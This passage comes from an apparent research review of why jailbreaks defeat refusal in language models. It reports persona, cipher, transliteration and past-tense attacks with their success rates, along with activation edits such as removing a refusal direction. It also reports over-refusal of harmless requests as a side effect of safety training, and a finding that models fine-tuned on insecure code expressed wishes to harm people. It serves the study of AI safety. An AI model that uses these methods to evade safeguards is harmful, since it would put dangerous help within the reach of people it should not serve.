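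To find the cause, Epifantsev and colleagues separated the prompt into parts. They took 154 questions that Llama had refused in most open-form attempts and measured the probability that its reply would begin with "I", the word that opened 99.5% of its open-form refusals and 1.7% of its other open-form answers. A sentence that only announced a multiple-choice question left the probability between 0.34 and 0.52. Adding an instruction to answer with only a letter cut it from about 0.5 to about 0.05. The result held for three wordings of the instruction, whether it was in the system prompt or the user's message. Qwen behaved similarly.

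This is close to what the competing-objectives view predicts, and it helps explain why wrappers work without a character. The question stays the same, but adding one harmless instruction that a refusal would violate removes most of the refusals. In *When Choices Become Risks* (2026), questions with only harmful options also raised violation rates across 14 models. Epifantsev and colleagues cite an earlier finding that when every option was wrong, alignment-trained models tended to pick one anyway, while base models declined more readily. This suggests that instruction following, which developers add after pretraining, has a separate effect.

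The result still does not rule out a change in the margin. A single letter helps an attacker much less than a paragraph of explanation, so a model might have learned to treat the letter as less harmful.

The evidence from inside the models is harder to interpret. Epifantsev and colleagues compared Llama's activations with the refusal direction using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. Questions the model mostly refused scored 0.11 to 0.12 in open form. In letter form they scored 0.035 to 0.038, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts, so the refusal signal hardly formed in the first place.

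They then switched off the ten attention heads (parts of a layer that move information between tokens) that contributed most to the answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of the refusal word rose about sixfold, from under 0.01 to about 0.05. It would have risen only about 1.5-fold if the probability lost by the correct letter had been shared proportionally among all other tokens. This is evidence that choosing a letter competes with refusing, at least in Llama, but refusal did not return in Qwen.

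However, the heads cannot explain the whole effect. They sit in roughly layers 24 to 31, but the refusal signal was already weak at layer 11, and a later layer can't change what an earlier one has computed for the same token. Something else in the prompt must have kept the signal low. Even after the intervention, the refusal word's probability was 0.05, far below the 0.5 it had when the prompt didn't demand a letter.

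Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, looked for the source of the tendency to continue a text, which competes with refusal. They ran an attack that exploits this tendency while switching off attention heads one at a time in two 7-billion-parameter models. If switching off a head made the attack succeed more often, they called it a safety head, and if less often, a continuation head. Because the heads were sorted this way, the two groups necessarily have opposite effects when switched off.

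Deng and colleagues tested a jailbreak attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat that succeeded on 58% of one set of requests. Multiplying the output of three safety heads by five cut the success rate to 16%, while doing the same to three continuation heads raised it to 92%. This is good evidence that safety and continuation conflict in this model under this attack. The researchers did not test role-play, so whether a persona works through the same heads is an open question.

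### Uneven frames and resistant models

Persona prompts varied widely in strength on GPT-4, although all of them set following instructions against refusing. The formula allows for this because each frame can change the base odds by a different amount. But a researcher can't predict which frame will be strongest just from knowing that the objectives conflict.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, show how hard that would be to predict. They used 75 base models of one billion parameters, pretrained on 25 data mixtures with three random seeds for each mixture (seeds are the numbers that fix the random choices in training). They then gave each base model the same safety training twice, with different seeds, which produced 150 models. The best of 91 attack templates on one model was still the best in 67% of comparisons after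 a new run of safety training, but in only 27% after a new run of pretraining.

The objectives and data were the same in each of those comparisons, so which template was strongest depended largely on chance in pretraining. Refusal behaviour on individual prompts was more stable, correlating at 0.811 between pretraining runs. The variation in the strongest template would make sense if frames worked through the base odds, which pretraining largely sets. But safety training also builds on the pretrained weights, so the margin may vary between runs too.

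The theory allows for models that resist role-play, because the safety objective can outweigh the objectives it conflicts with. In the third row of the table, a margin/b of 12 makes the same frame almost useless. Developers can raise the margin on framed requests by training on them. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) does this with between 830 and 1,330 requests that the model refuses when asked plainly but answers inside a jailbreak, including role-play. Resistance also varied between two OpenAI models tested by Wei and colleagues. The persona prompt that got GPT-4 to answer 24 of 32 requests got the older GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer 31, though the models differed in more than their safety training.

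Claude v1.3 refused even a harmless control request inside the role-play prompts, so its training had apparently made it refuse the role-play whatever the request. Llama 3.1 8B is harder to reconcile with the simple version of the formula, because it refused questions inside persona prompts that it would answer when asked plainly. If the margin stays fixed, a frame that lowers the base model's odds of refusal cannot have this effect. Either those personas made refusal more likely in the base model, or training had raised the margin for prompts like them.

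If the margin can change with every frame, the formula can fit any result. A researcher could make it testable by putting the same request in many frames and measuring an open-weight model's odds of refusal in each, both before safety training (the base odds) and after. If the margin is fixed, the logarithm of the odds should rise by the same amount, margin/b, in every frame. A much smaller rise in one frame would mean that the frame changed the reward for refusing or fell outside what safety training covered.

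## The view that refusal belongs to the assistant character

The odds formula doesn't explain why a role or a story makes refusal less likely. One answer is that refusing is the habit of a particular character. During pretraining, a model learns to write in the voices of many kinds of people. Later training selects one of them, a helpful assistant who turns down harmful requests, and a persona attack gets the model to write as someone else. When the bakery's model plays a retired baker who shares every recipe, it writes without the assistant's reluctance to share them.

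### From role play to persona selection

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how a pretrained model can act as a chat assistant without any safety training. A hidden prompt contains a description of the assistant and some sample dialogue, and the model continues the script. The description is short, so whatever the user types extends or overrides it. A user can therefore move the model, deliberately or not, into a role its designers never intended. The model has many roles to draw on because its training data includes novels, screenplays and interviews.

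Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to a player of twenty questions who never picks an object and only keeps each answer consistent with the earlier ones. In the same way, the model isn't fixed to one character in advance. Many characters usually fit the conversation so far, and each new line rules some out. Shanahan and colleagues also reject the idea that a jailbreak exposes the model's true self, because in their view its behavior is "role-play all the way down".

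One way to express this picture is as a weighted average over characters c:

P(refusal | prompt) = Σ P(c | prompt) × P(refusal | c, prompt)

Suppose the assistant refuses a request 95% of the time and the retired baker refuses it 5% of the time. If a plain request gives the assistant 99% of the weight, the model refuses about 94% of the time. If a persona prompt cuts the assistant's weight to 10%, the model refuses 14% of the time, although neither character has changed. (These numbers are invented.)

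In *The Persona Selection Model*, the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the idea to safety-trained models. They propose that safety training mainly refines the model's picture of one character, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the product behaves. They don't claim the idea is original, and much of their evidence concerns how training generalizes. For example, models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests also start to express a wish to harm people. This is easier to explain if the model learned what sort of character would write such code than if it learned only a coding habit. The wider change does not appear when the training prompts ask for insecure code, because a helpful assistant might also write it on request.

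These results are about training rather than jailbreaks. The Pythia test described earlier is more relevant, because a short description of a polite assistant was enough to make a base model refuse.

### Finding the assistant inside a model

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this character in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used 275 roles, from reviewers to ghosts, and gave each role five system prompts and 240 questions, for 1,200 responses per role. A judge model picked out the responses in which the model adopted the role. The researchers averaged the activations over those responses for each role, and separately over responses in which the model answered as itself. The Assistant Axis is the average for the model answering as itself minus the mean of the role averages.

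Subtracting two averages always produces some direction, so the axis needs independent support. Lu and colleagues found that the direction along which the roles differed most was close to the axis, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model. Consultants and reviewers were at the assistant's end, and bards and ghosts at the other. They also added the axis to the activations of two base models, which then wrote more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals. The assistant therefore seems to draw on characters that the model learned in pretraining, as the view requires.

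The researchers then tested 1,100 combinations of a persona prompt and a harmful question. These got harmful responses 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. Pushing the activations towards the assistant's end of the axis made harmful responses much less common. Refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. The model usually still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer, such as suggesting a boycott instead of sabotage. The assistant character may therefore bring with it a general tendency to avoid harm, with refusal as only one part of it.

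A constant push also affects conversations in which nothing has gone wrong. Lu and colleagues therefore developed *activation capping*, which intervenes only when the model has moved too far from the assistant. At each chosen layer, it replaces the activations h with

h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis scaled to length one, h·v is the model's position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3v and raises the position to 5. The researchers took τ from the range of positions in 912,000 earlier responses, and the 25th percentile worked best.

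Capping eight layers of Qwen and sixteen of Llama cut harmful responses to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%. Overall performance did not fall on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers used these same evaluations to choose the layers and the threshold, so the benefit may be smaller on new prompts. Many attacks still worked, because a 60% cut from a starting rate of at least 65.3% leaves a rate of at least 26%.

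Capping is the best causal evidence for the character view, because it changes the model's position while keeping the prompt the same. But the test included only persona jailbreaks. The view would gain more support if capping worked well against personas but did little against encodings or data-file wrappers.

### Whether the character matters in itself

The competing-objectives explanation already gives one reason why persona prompts work, which is that they contain both instructions to follow and a text to continue. If refusal belongs to the assistant character, the choice of character should also matter, even when the surrounding instructions stay the same.

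It is fairly clear that persona prompts alone can lower refusal. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, report reductions of 50–70% across several models. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), which ran classic psychology experiments on language models, found that each of two personas also sharply reduced refusal on a socially sensitive task. Both personas described personality traits, so the experiment can't show whether a name alone would have had the same effect.

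Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, ran a more controlled test. They prepared jailbreaks against seven models with their default settings, then reused the prompts after adding one of five ordinary personality descriptions to the system prompt. On Llama-2-7B, a conscientious personality raised one attack's success rate from 2% to 58%. On Llama 3.1 8B, another attack's success rate fell from 54% to as little as 2%, depending on the personality. The personality a model is given can therefore greatly change an attack's success rate, even when the attack stays the same.

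The details fit the character view less well. Harmful requests without a jailbreak succeeded 0% of the time under every personality, so changing the personality alone never stopped the refusals. It is also odd that a conscientious character would be more willing to help with a crime. The same personality changed the success rates of the other two attacks on Llama-2-7B by only 4 and 0 percentage points, and Park and colleagues found no trait that was consistently safe or unsafe. They suggest that safety training may not carry over evenly to different system prompts.

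Another objection comes from *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026), which found that adding a persona to a role-play prompt raises harmful compliance by only 12.4 points once the scenario and instructions are present. Defenders of the view can reply that a scenario can imply a character without naming one, as a military intelligence briefing implies an analyst. This is plausible, but it makes the view harder to test, because if every scenario counts as a hidden persona, almost any successful frame will seem to confirm it.

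### Whether drift comes before compliance

If a persona attack works by moving the model away from the assistant character, that shift should be measurable before the model gives a harmful answer. Lu and colleagues tested this in two-question conversations. The model first answered a harmless question in one of the 275 roles, and the researchers measured its position on the axis. They then asked one of 440 harmful questions. The further the model was from the assistant end of the axis in its first answer, the more often its second answer was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. When the first answer was near the assistant end, the second was very rarely harmful.

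Those correlations mean that position accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers. The new character's identity explains some of the rest. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. The role prompt could also have caused both the drift and the compliance, so the order of events doesn't prove that one caused the other.

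One of the paper's case studies avoids part of this problem. Lu and colleagues told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and it consistently answered unethical requests. After a series of ordinary requests for explanations, its position returned to the assistant's range, and it refused the next harmful question in half of the reruns. The instruction to play the broker was still in place, so these refusals are hard to explain if that instruction alone had been suppressing refusal. But this was one conversation, and the question it refused was about a different crime.

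Models can also drift from the assistant persona without an attack. In simulated conversations, the three models stayed close to it during coding and writing but moved away when users disclosed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models from ten organisations and found substantial drift in some of them even during long coding sessions. The drift mainly affected how the models described themselves and their register. A model can therefore move away from its usual persona without becoming willing to help with harmful requests.

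### How much of the assistant remains

A role-play persona probably adds to the assistant character instead of replacing it, contrary to the simplest version of the view. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) broke the activations of Gemma-3-4B into separate features and compared the default assistant with four role-play personas, including a janitor and a dog, and with characters in stories that the model wrote. The role-play personas kept a core of features associated with the assistant and added their own. The story characters lacked this core. At the middle layer studied, 44 of the selected features were present in both the assistant and role-play settings, but only seven in both the assistant and story settings.

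If refusal depends on that core, asking for a story should weaken it more than assigning the model a role. Danilov and colleagues used emotional messages rather than harmful requests, so they did not test this.

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, tried to connect persona and refusal directly. They found a direction for a compliant persona and added it to Llama-3.1-8B at layer 20, which cut refusals from 97.4% to 1.6%. Removing that direction at the same layer brought refusals back to 96.8%, while removing a random direction had no effect. Removing a direction where it has just been added mostly cancels the edit, so this recovery is weaker evidence than it looks. Over half of the steered responses were also incoherent or otherwise degenerate. The "compliant persona" may also be little more than a tendency to obey.

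Zhong and Li also found that the refusal direction was nearly unrelated to the Assistant Axis, with cosine similarities of −0.118 in Llama and −0.060 in Qwen. If refusing were simply part of being the assistant, the two should point in similar directions. They could still interact in later layers, but a model's distance from the assistant character doesn't directly measure how likely it is to refuse.

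*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that some replies to role-play attacks opened with a disclaimer and then returned to the harmful answer, as if the model had gone back into character. When refusal was strengthened, 38.0% of the attacks still succeeded, compared with 79.5% when the component added by the role-play was suppressed and 17.5% when both were done. Suppressing the persona component therefore helped when combined with stronger refusal, but it did not restore refusal by itself.

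A model can also refuse when it isn't writing as the assistant. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a set of dangerous instructions as a plain document, outside any conversation, and the model always changed the subject. They suggest that the assistant's traits may carry over into everything the model writes. They also note that later training creates a few new features, some related to refusal, so refusal doesn't come entirely from a character learned in pretraining.

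The same leakage could explain why models play villains less convincingly. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had models play 800 fictional characters and scored how well each response fitted the character. The average score fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 2.62 for villains, with most of the drop between flawed but good characters and selfish ones. If safety training affected only the assistant, it should not have made the villains less convincing. Leakage can reconcile the character view with this result, but if the assistant's habits can carry over into other roles, the view no longer predicts that refusal will disappear when the character changes.

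### Why an encoding leaves the character in place

A request in cipher is usually sent as an ordinary user message that doesn't specify which character should answer, so the assistant keeps nearly all the weight in the model's average over characters. If the model decodes the request, the assistant still replies, and it refuses. A prompt that asks the model to play a retired baker changes which character is answering before the user requests the recipe. This would explain why persona attacks usually succeed more often than encoded requests.

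Marks and colleagues make a related argument about strings of apparent nonsense that an algorithm has optimised to defeat refusal. They doubt that such a string makes the model expect a more compliant assistant. They think the model is still portraying the assistant but doing it badly, as a drunk author might get a familiar character wrong. Unlike these strings, a cipher carries a readable message, but it too could impair the portrayal without replacing the character.

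Structured wrappers are harder to explain on this view, because they work without naming a character. A defender could reply that a prompt can displace the assistant without introducing another character. Marks and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Opus 4.5 received only a placeholder from a programming template and continued it as code instead of answering as the assistant. But most wrappers contain a clear request, so a conflict between format instructions and refusal explains more directly why they work.

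The character view is also hard to reconcile with the success of some encoded requests. GPT-4 answered some harmful requests written in Base64, although the encoding did not give it a different persona. If the assistant character was still answering, its tendency to refuse must not have generalized to Base64 text.

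## The view that safety training covers less than the model can read

Wei and colleagues attribute the success of some Base64 requests on GPT-4 to **mismatched generalization**. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model learns to follow instructions in forms that don't appear in its refusal examples. The model may carry out a harmful request in one of those forms because it never learned to refuse requests written that way.

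### Why a refusal might not carry over

Suppose the bakery's developers train their model to withhold the cake recipe using thousands of example questions, all in plain English. Several habits would do equally well in that training. The model might learn to refuse whenever a customer wants the recipe, however the customer asks, or it might learn to refuse only when an English question contains certain words. Both habits produce refusals on the training examples. But if a customer asks in Base64 and the model can read it, the first habit leads the model to refuse and the second leads it to give out the recipe.

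Wei and colleagues could only infer that safety training probably contained nothing as unnatural as Base64. Such gaps are plausible because researchers have paid little attention even to widely used languages other than English, as Yong and Kreutzer (2025) found when they reviewed nearly 300 publications on language-model safety from 2020 to 2024. Companies' private training data may be broader than the published research.

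A prompt in readable English can also be unfamiliar. Wei and colleagues tested an attack that put the harmful request among a series of unrelated ones. GPT-4 answered 14 of the 32 harmful requests and Claude v1.3 answered 15. Claude v1.3's much stronger resistance to role-play could be explained by which kinds of prompt its developer covered in safety training. Wei and colleagues also count unusual output formats among the gaps in that training, so this view offers a separate explanation of why structured wrappers work.

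An encoded request can work only if the model can read it. Mismatched generalization alone leaves out this condition. It predicts that encodings should do very well, because a cipher looks even less like a typical refusal example than a story does, but most comparisons found the opposite.

### The reading condition

The chance that an attack succeeds is roughly

r × (1 − f)

where r is the chance that the model recovers the request and f is the chance that it refuses once it has done so. A story in plain English has an r close to 1. If the model refuses 65% of such stories, the attack succeeds 35% of the time. If the same model can read a cipher only 30% of the time, the cipher can't succeed more than 30% of the time, even if the model never refuses what it reads. (These numbers are invented.) Safety training could therefore cover ciphers much less well than stories, and ciphers would still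 succeed less often.

Results for two OpenAI models from 2023 show how much an encoded attack depends on the model's ability to read the encoding. When Wei and colleagues sent GPT-3.5 Turbo the 32 requests in Base64, 29 of the outcomes (0.91) were unclear, usually a sign that the model had not understood. It refused two requests and answered one (0.03). GPT-4 had no unclear outcomes, refusing 21 requests and answering 11 (0.34). GPT-4, the more capable model, was therefore more vulnerable to Base64 than GPT-3.5 Turbo, although the best persona prompt worked less often on it.

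GPT-4 refused 21 of the 32 requests in Base64, which is evidence against the strongest version of the view. It refused 30 when asked plainly, so most of its refusals carried over to Base64. The attack also asked for the answer in Base64. Encoding only the request got three answers, little better than asking plainly, and asking only for an encoded reply got two. Doing both got 11, so some of the attack's success came from the form of the answer. Wei and colleagues infer that the opening of the model's reply influences whether it refuses.

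A model can also fail to refuse a request without being able to help with it. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o mini refused a mildly harmful question in plain English, but when the same question came in Base64, it began its encoded reply with a word of agreement and continued with near-nonsense.

*Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (Huang, Li and Tang, 2024) later found that ciphers worked best at a middling difficulty, which was higher for more capable models. The formula can produce this pattern if a model refuses more reliably the more easily it can read a text. In the simplest case, where f equals r, the chance of success is r × (1 − r). This is zero for a cipher that the model can't read and for one that it reads perfectly, and it peaks at 25% when the model can read half the messages.

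### How much ability a cipher costs

A model that spends effort decoding a cipher may answer less accurately, a loss researchers call the **jailbreak tax**. In May 2026 Anthropic researchers measured it for the collection of 28 mostly cipher-based jailbreaks mentioned earlier, using five sets of multiple-choice questions about biological knowledge and reasoning. For each combination of jailbreak and question set, they tried ten ways of prompting the model and kept the best score. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy and Claude Opus 4.6, at maximum thinking effort, lost 7.7%. These losses are relative, so a model that normally got 60% of the questions right would get about 40% right with Haiku's loss and 55% with Opus's.

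As models improved, the loss from role-play and similar attacks dropped sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 and then stayed below 10%, while the loss from complex ciphers shrank more gradually. In an audit of one question set on three models, Opus 4.5 decoded some ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, and decoding success correlated strongly with accuracy (r = 0.793), accounting for about 63% of its variation. Some of this correlation may arise because stronger models are better at both decoding and biology.

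The tax measures how much ability a model retains under a jailbreak, but does not directly measure how often the model refuses harmful requests. A model could answer biology questions in a cipher almost perfectly and still refuse every request for a weapon written in that cipher. In the formula, the study is good evidence that r is rising for many ciphers, but it leaves f unknown.

### Whether refusal spreads too

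If r keeps rising and f stays low, encoded requests should eventually succeed more often than framing attacks. Wei and colleagues expected this kind of growth, arguing that larger models acquire new abilities without any guarantee that safety training extends to them. They concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model. Their example was ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places. GPT-4 gave unclear responses to 20 of the 32 ROT13 requests, and they suggested that GPT-5 might be able to read the cipher.

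OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) includes an example in which the reasoning model o1 receives a request in ROT13, decodes it in its private reasoning, compares it with company policy and refuses. OpenAI chose this example to illustrate a new training method, so it doesn't show how often o1 refuses such requests. But it shows how a reasoning model can avoid the mismatch between what it can read and what its safety training covers, by turning an unfamiliar input into familiar text before deciding what to do.

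Fixed templates, including ciphers, very rarely succeeded in Franco's test of Opus 4.8, which also suggests that refusal now covers more of what the model can read. If Opus 4.8 reads ciphers about as well as Opus 4.6 did, the result is probably not due to an inability to read them. But Anthropic may have just trained the model to refuse requests in well-known ciphers, in which case a new cipher could succeed more often.

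Languages provide much more evidence on whether refusal spreads. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated 572 harmful requests into 13 languages and measured how often three models complied. These are the results for five of the 14 languages, counting English:

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
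| English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| German | 3.5% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Russian | 3.8% | 9.6% | 2.6% |
| Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

Refusal carried over well to German and Russian, less well to Korean, and poorly to Yoruba. Wang and colleagues also found that removing the refusal direction computed from English prompts made the models comply in the other languages. Removing directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts had much the same effect. The models therefore seem to use one refusal mechanism for many languages, so developers may not have to build a new one for each.

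The mechanism works less well in languages with little training text. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-14B with three more languages. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Adding the English refusal direction cut compliance to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik.

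In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) looked for where refusal breaks down. They sorted 23 languages by their share of a large web archive. Three models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the best-represented languages, 78.9% in the middle group and 43.9% in the least-represented group. In that last group, the models also refused 9.8% of harmless requests, a difference of about 34 percentage points between their refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests.

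The models still held some information about harm in languages where they often failed to refuse. Aziz and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from well-represented languages and used it to score prompts in the others. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. But harmful prompts scored lower than in well-represented languages, so fewer reached the level at which the model usually refused. Adding more of the direction restored many of the refusals.

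Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, got less encouraging results with a different set of prompts. They also found a signal too weak to trigger refusal in many languages, but in Yoruba and Zulu their test for harmfulness fell close to chance in the models' later layers. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one of similar length and structure, while the dataset that Aziz and colleagues extended drew its harmless prompts from a general collection of instructions. Some of the separation Aziz and colleagues found may therefore reflect subject or style instead of harm.

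Other studies have also found that safety is uneven across languages. *AfriGuard* (2026) found low refusal rates for unsafe prompts in most of ten African languages and higher rates for the same prompts in English. But in *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a Llama model failed most often in English.

None of these studies controlled which languages the safety training used, so a model may refuse in German because its training included German examples. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite better evidence that the effects of training spread across languages, from earlier experiments in which preference training in English also changed behaviour in other languages.

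If ciphers behave like languages, a model will refuse more reliably as it learns to read them better, and encodings may never work more often than framing. The comparison is limited because German and Tajik, unlike ciphers, are used for ordinary writing, which models are trained on. Transliteration, which writes one language in another's script, is closer to an encoding. Ifebi and colleagues found that for some widely used languages with non-Latin scripts, it raised the measured attack success rate on Llama 3.1 8B to 97% or more. They counted as a success any reply that wasn't a refusal and passed basic checks of language and length, so the rate could include replies to requests the model had misunderstood.

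Mixtures of languages are also hard to cover because there are so many of them. The 18 languages in the Minionese benchmark can form 153 pairs, and a developer who covers each language separately has covered none of the pairs. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) warns that safety training can degrade on mixed-language prompts. Ifebi and colleagues found that such prompts remained at least moderately effective in every group of languages, including those where transliteration rarely worked.

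### Frames as unfamiliar text

A frame can also be unfamiliar to safety training. Refusal examples are often short, direct requests, while a story or a professional briefing surrounds the request with other material. The model can read all of it, so r stays close to 1 and the attacker loses nothing by using the unfamiliar form. The best explanation mismatched generalization can give for the usual ranking is that the model reliably understands frames, even though they may be closer to the safety training than ciphers are.

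The clearest example is a change of tense, which alters a request much less than putting it in a story. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had another model reword 100 harmful requests as questions about how people did these things in the past. According to one judge, GPT-4o gave violating answers to 1% of the direct requests and 57% of the reworded ones on the first attempt, rising to 88% with up to 20 attempts per request. A second judge, which required specific details, put the 20-attempt figure at 65%. By the first judge's scoring, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 0% to 53% over 20 attempts, and Llama 3 8B from 0% to 27%.

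If the problem is missing coverage, adding past-tense examples to the training data should fix it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on refusals of past-tense versions of 50 requests, mixed with ordinary conversations, and tested it on the other 50. They also counted refusals of borderline but harmless requests:

| Share of refusals in the training mix | Past-tense attack success | Refusals of harmless requests |
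|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The fix worked on requests that the training had not included, so the model had learned something general about the past tense. But the attack's success rate fell close to zero only when the model also refused at least 22% of the harmless requests. Part of the improvement may have come from the model becoming more likely to refuse anything that looks risky.

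Andriushchenko and Flammarion thought that refusal generalizes across languages because models represent the same idea similarly in each, while different tenses need distinct representations. The later results for Yoruba and Tajik weaken the explanation for languages. The weakness to past-tense requests has lasted longer. *PAST2HARM* (2026) exploits it in multimodal models and also attributes it to refusal data written mostly in the present tense.

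Missing coverage is only one possible reason, though. Future-tense versions worked less well than past-tense ones, with success rates of 61% on GPT-4o and only 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the training data may contain more harmful requests about the future, or that models may treat questions about history as more benign. The second possibility is reasonable, because many people who ask how something was done in the past are interested in history.

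The past-tense attack also worked on two early reasoning models, succeeding on 84% of requests with o1-mini and 78% with o1-preview, though the answers tended to be less specific. In the successful cases, the summary of the model's reasoning described the request as possibly harmful, and the model often answered anyway because the question was historical. The models had apparently detected the possible harm, so a lack of past-tense refusal examples can't be the whole explanation unless it affected what they did after detecting it.

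The coverage view also doesn't easily explain why rules forbidding the usual refusals worked on GPT-4 while inverted versions of those rules, which were equally odd, did not. If unfamiliarity alone weakened refusal, both should have worked. The view is also hard to test as long as researchers judge familiarity by which attacks succeed, because they can then call any successful frame uncovered and any failed one covered. To test it fairly, researchers would need to train models on known safety data, measure how much each new prompt differs from that data, and predict which prompts the models will refuse before running the attacks.

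## Whether the model still recognises harm under a frame

A model that answers a harmful request inside a story may have recognised the harm and answered anyway, which is possible on both the competing-objectives view and the character view. But if safety training never covered stories, the model might not have recognised the harm at all.

Refusal rates can't show whether a model still recognises harm under a frame, so researchers have looked at its activations. They use "recognising harm" in a limited sense, which requires at a minimum that the activations differ between harmful and harmless requests. Better evidence comes from changing that difference and checking whether the model then judges the request differently.

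### The refusal direction

Much of this research uses a method that Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) described in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. As in the bakery example, they subtracted one average from another, using a chat model's activations x at one layer and one token position:

r = average of x over harmful prompts − average of x over harmless prompts

After scaling r to length one, they removed it from the activations by replacing x with

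x − (r·x) r

Here r·x is how far x lies along the direction r, and the formula subtracts that component from x. For example, if the activations had only two numbers, with r = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 10), then r·x would be 11. The formula would subtract 11r, or (6.6, 8.8), leaving (−1.6, 1.2), which has no component along r. The part of x at right angles to r does not change. The researchers did this at every layer and token so that later layers could not restore the direction.

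To add the direction, Arditi and colleagues replaced x with x + a r at a single layer, where a sets the strength. Both edits changed refusal as expected in all 13 open-weight chat models they tested, the largest with 72 billion parameters. They also found that optimised strings of apparent nonsense defeat refusal partly by suppressing this direction.

These results show that the direction controls refusal, but they do not show what it represents. The harmful prompts were also the ones the model refused, so the difference between the averages could reflect the model's assessment of harm, its preparation to refuse, or both.

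### More than one refusal direction

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They started from a random direction and adjusted it until adding it made the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it made the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

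Removing the optimised directions had fewer side effects. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, Qwen 2.5 14B scored 70.8 without an edit, 63.3 with the averaged direction removed and 67.9 with the optimised one removed. The averaged direction therefore seems to contain some information unrelated to refusal.

Wollschläger and colleagues then found whole regions in which every direction controls refusal. Each region is a cone, made of all the mixtures

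w1 b1 + w2 b2 + … + wn bn

where the b's are directions at right angles to one another and no weight w is negative. Right angles do not guarantee that two directions work separately, since later layers can combine them. The researchers therefore also looked for directions that stayed unaffected when they removed the others, and found several. So if a frame weakens one refusal direction, other refusal signals may still be active.

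Models also refuse for reasons other than safety. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for 11 sets of prompts, including requests for help with crimes, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions too incomplete to answer. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly unrelated. Removing the safety direction mostly ended safety refusals, but the models still declined about 30% to 50% of the prompts that lacked information, exceeded their abilities or treated them as human.

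However, adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together, and the choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal. If even the direction for incomplete questions can make a model refuse a harmful request, getting a model to refuse again doesn't show that the edit restored its recognition of harm.

### Separating harmfulness from refusal

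To distinguish a prompt's harmfulness from the model's refusal, a researcher needs prompts where one occurs without the other. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones it had refused, all without a jailbreak. They compared these with the usual cases, in which the model refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one.

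Zhao and colleagues measured activations at the last token of the user's message and at the last token of the whole prompt. A chat prompt normally ends with a few template tokens, which follow the user's message and introduce the model's reply. They chose these two positions because they had noticed that models refused harmful requests much less often without the template tokens, which suggested that refusal forms there.

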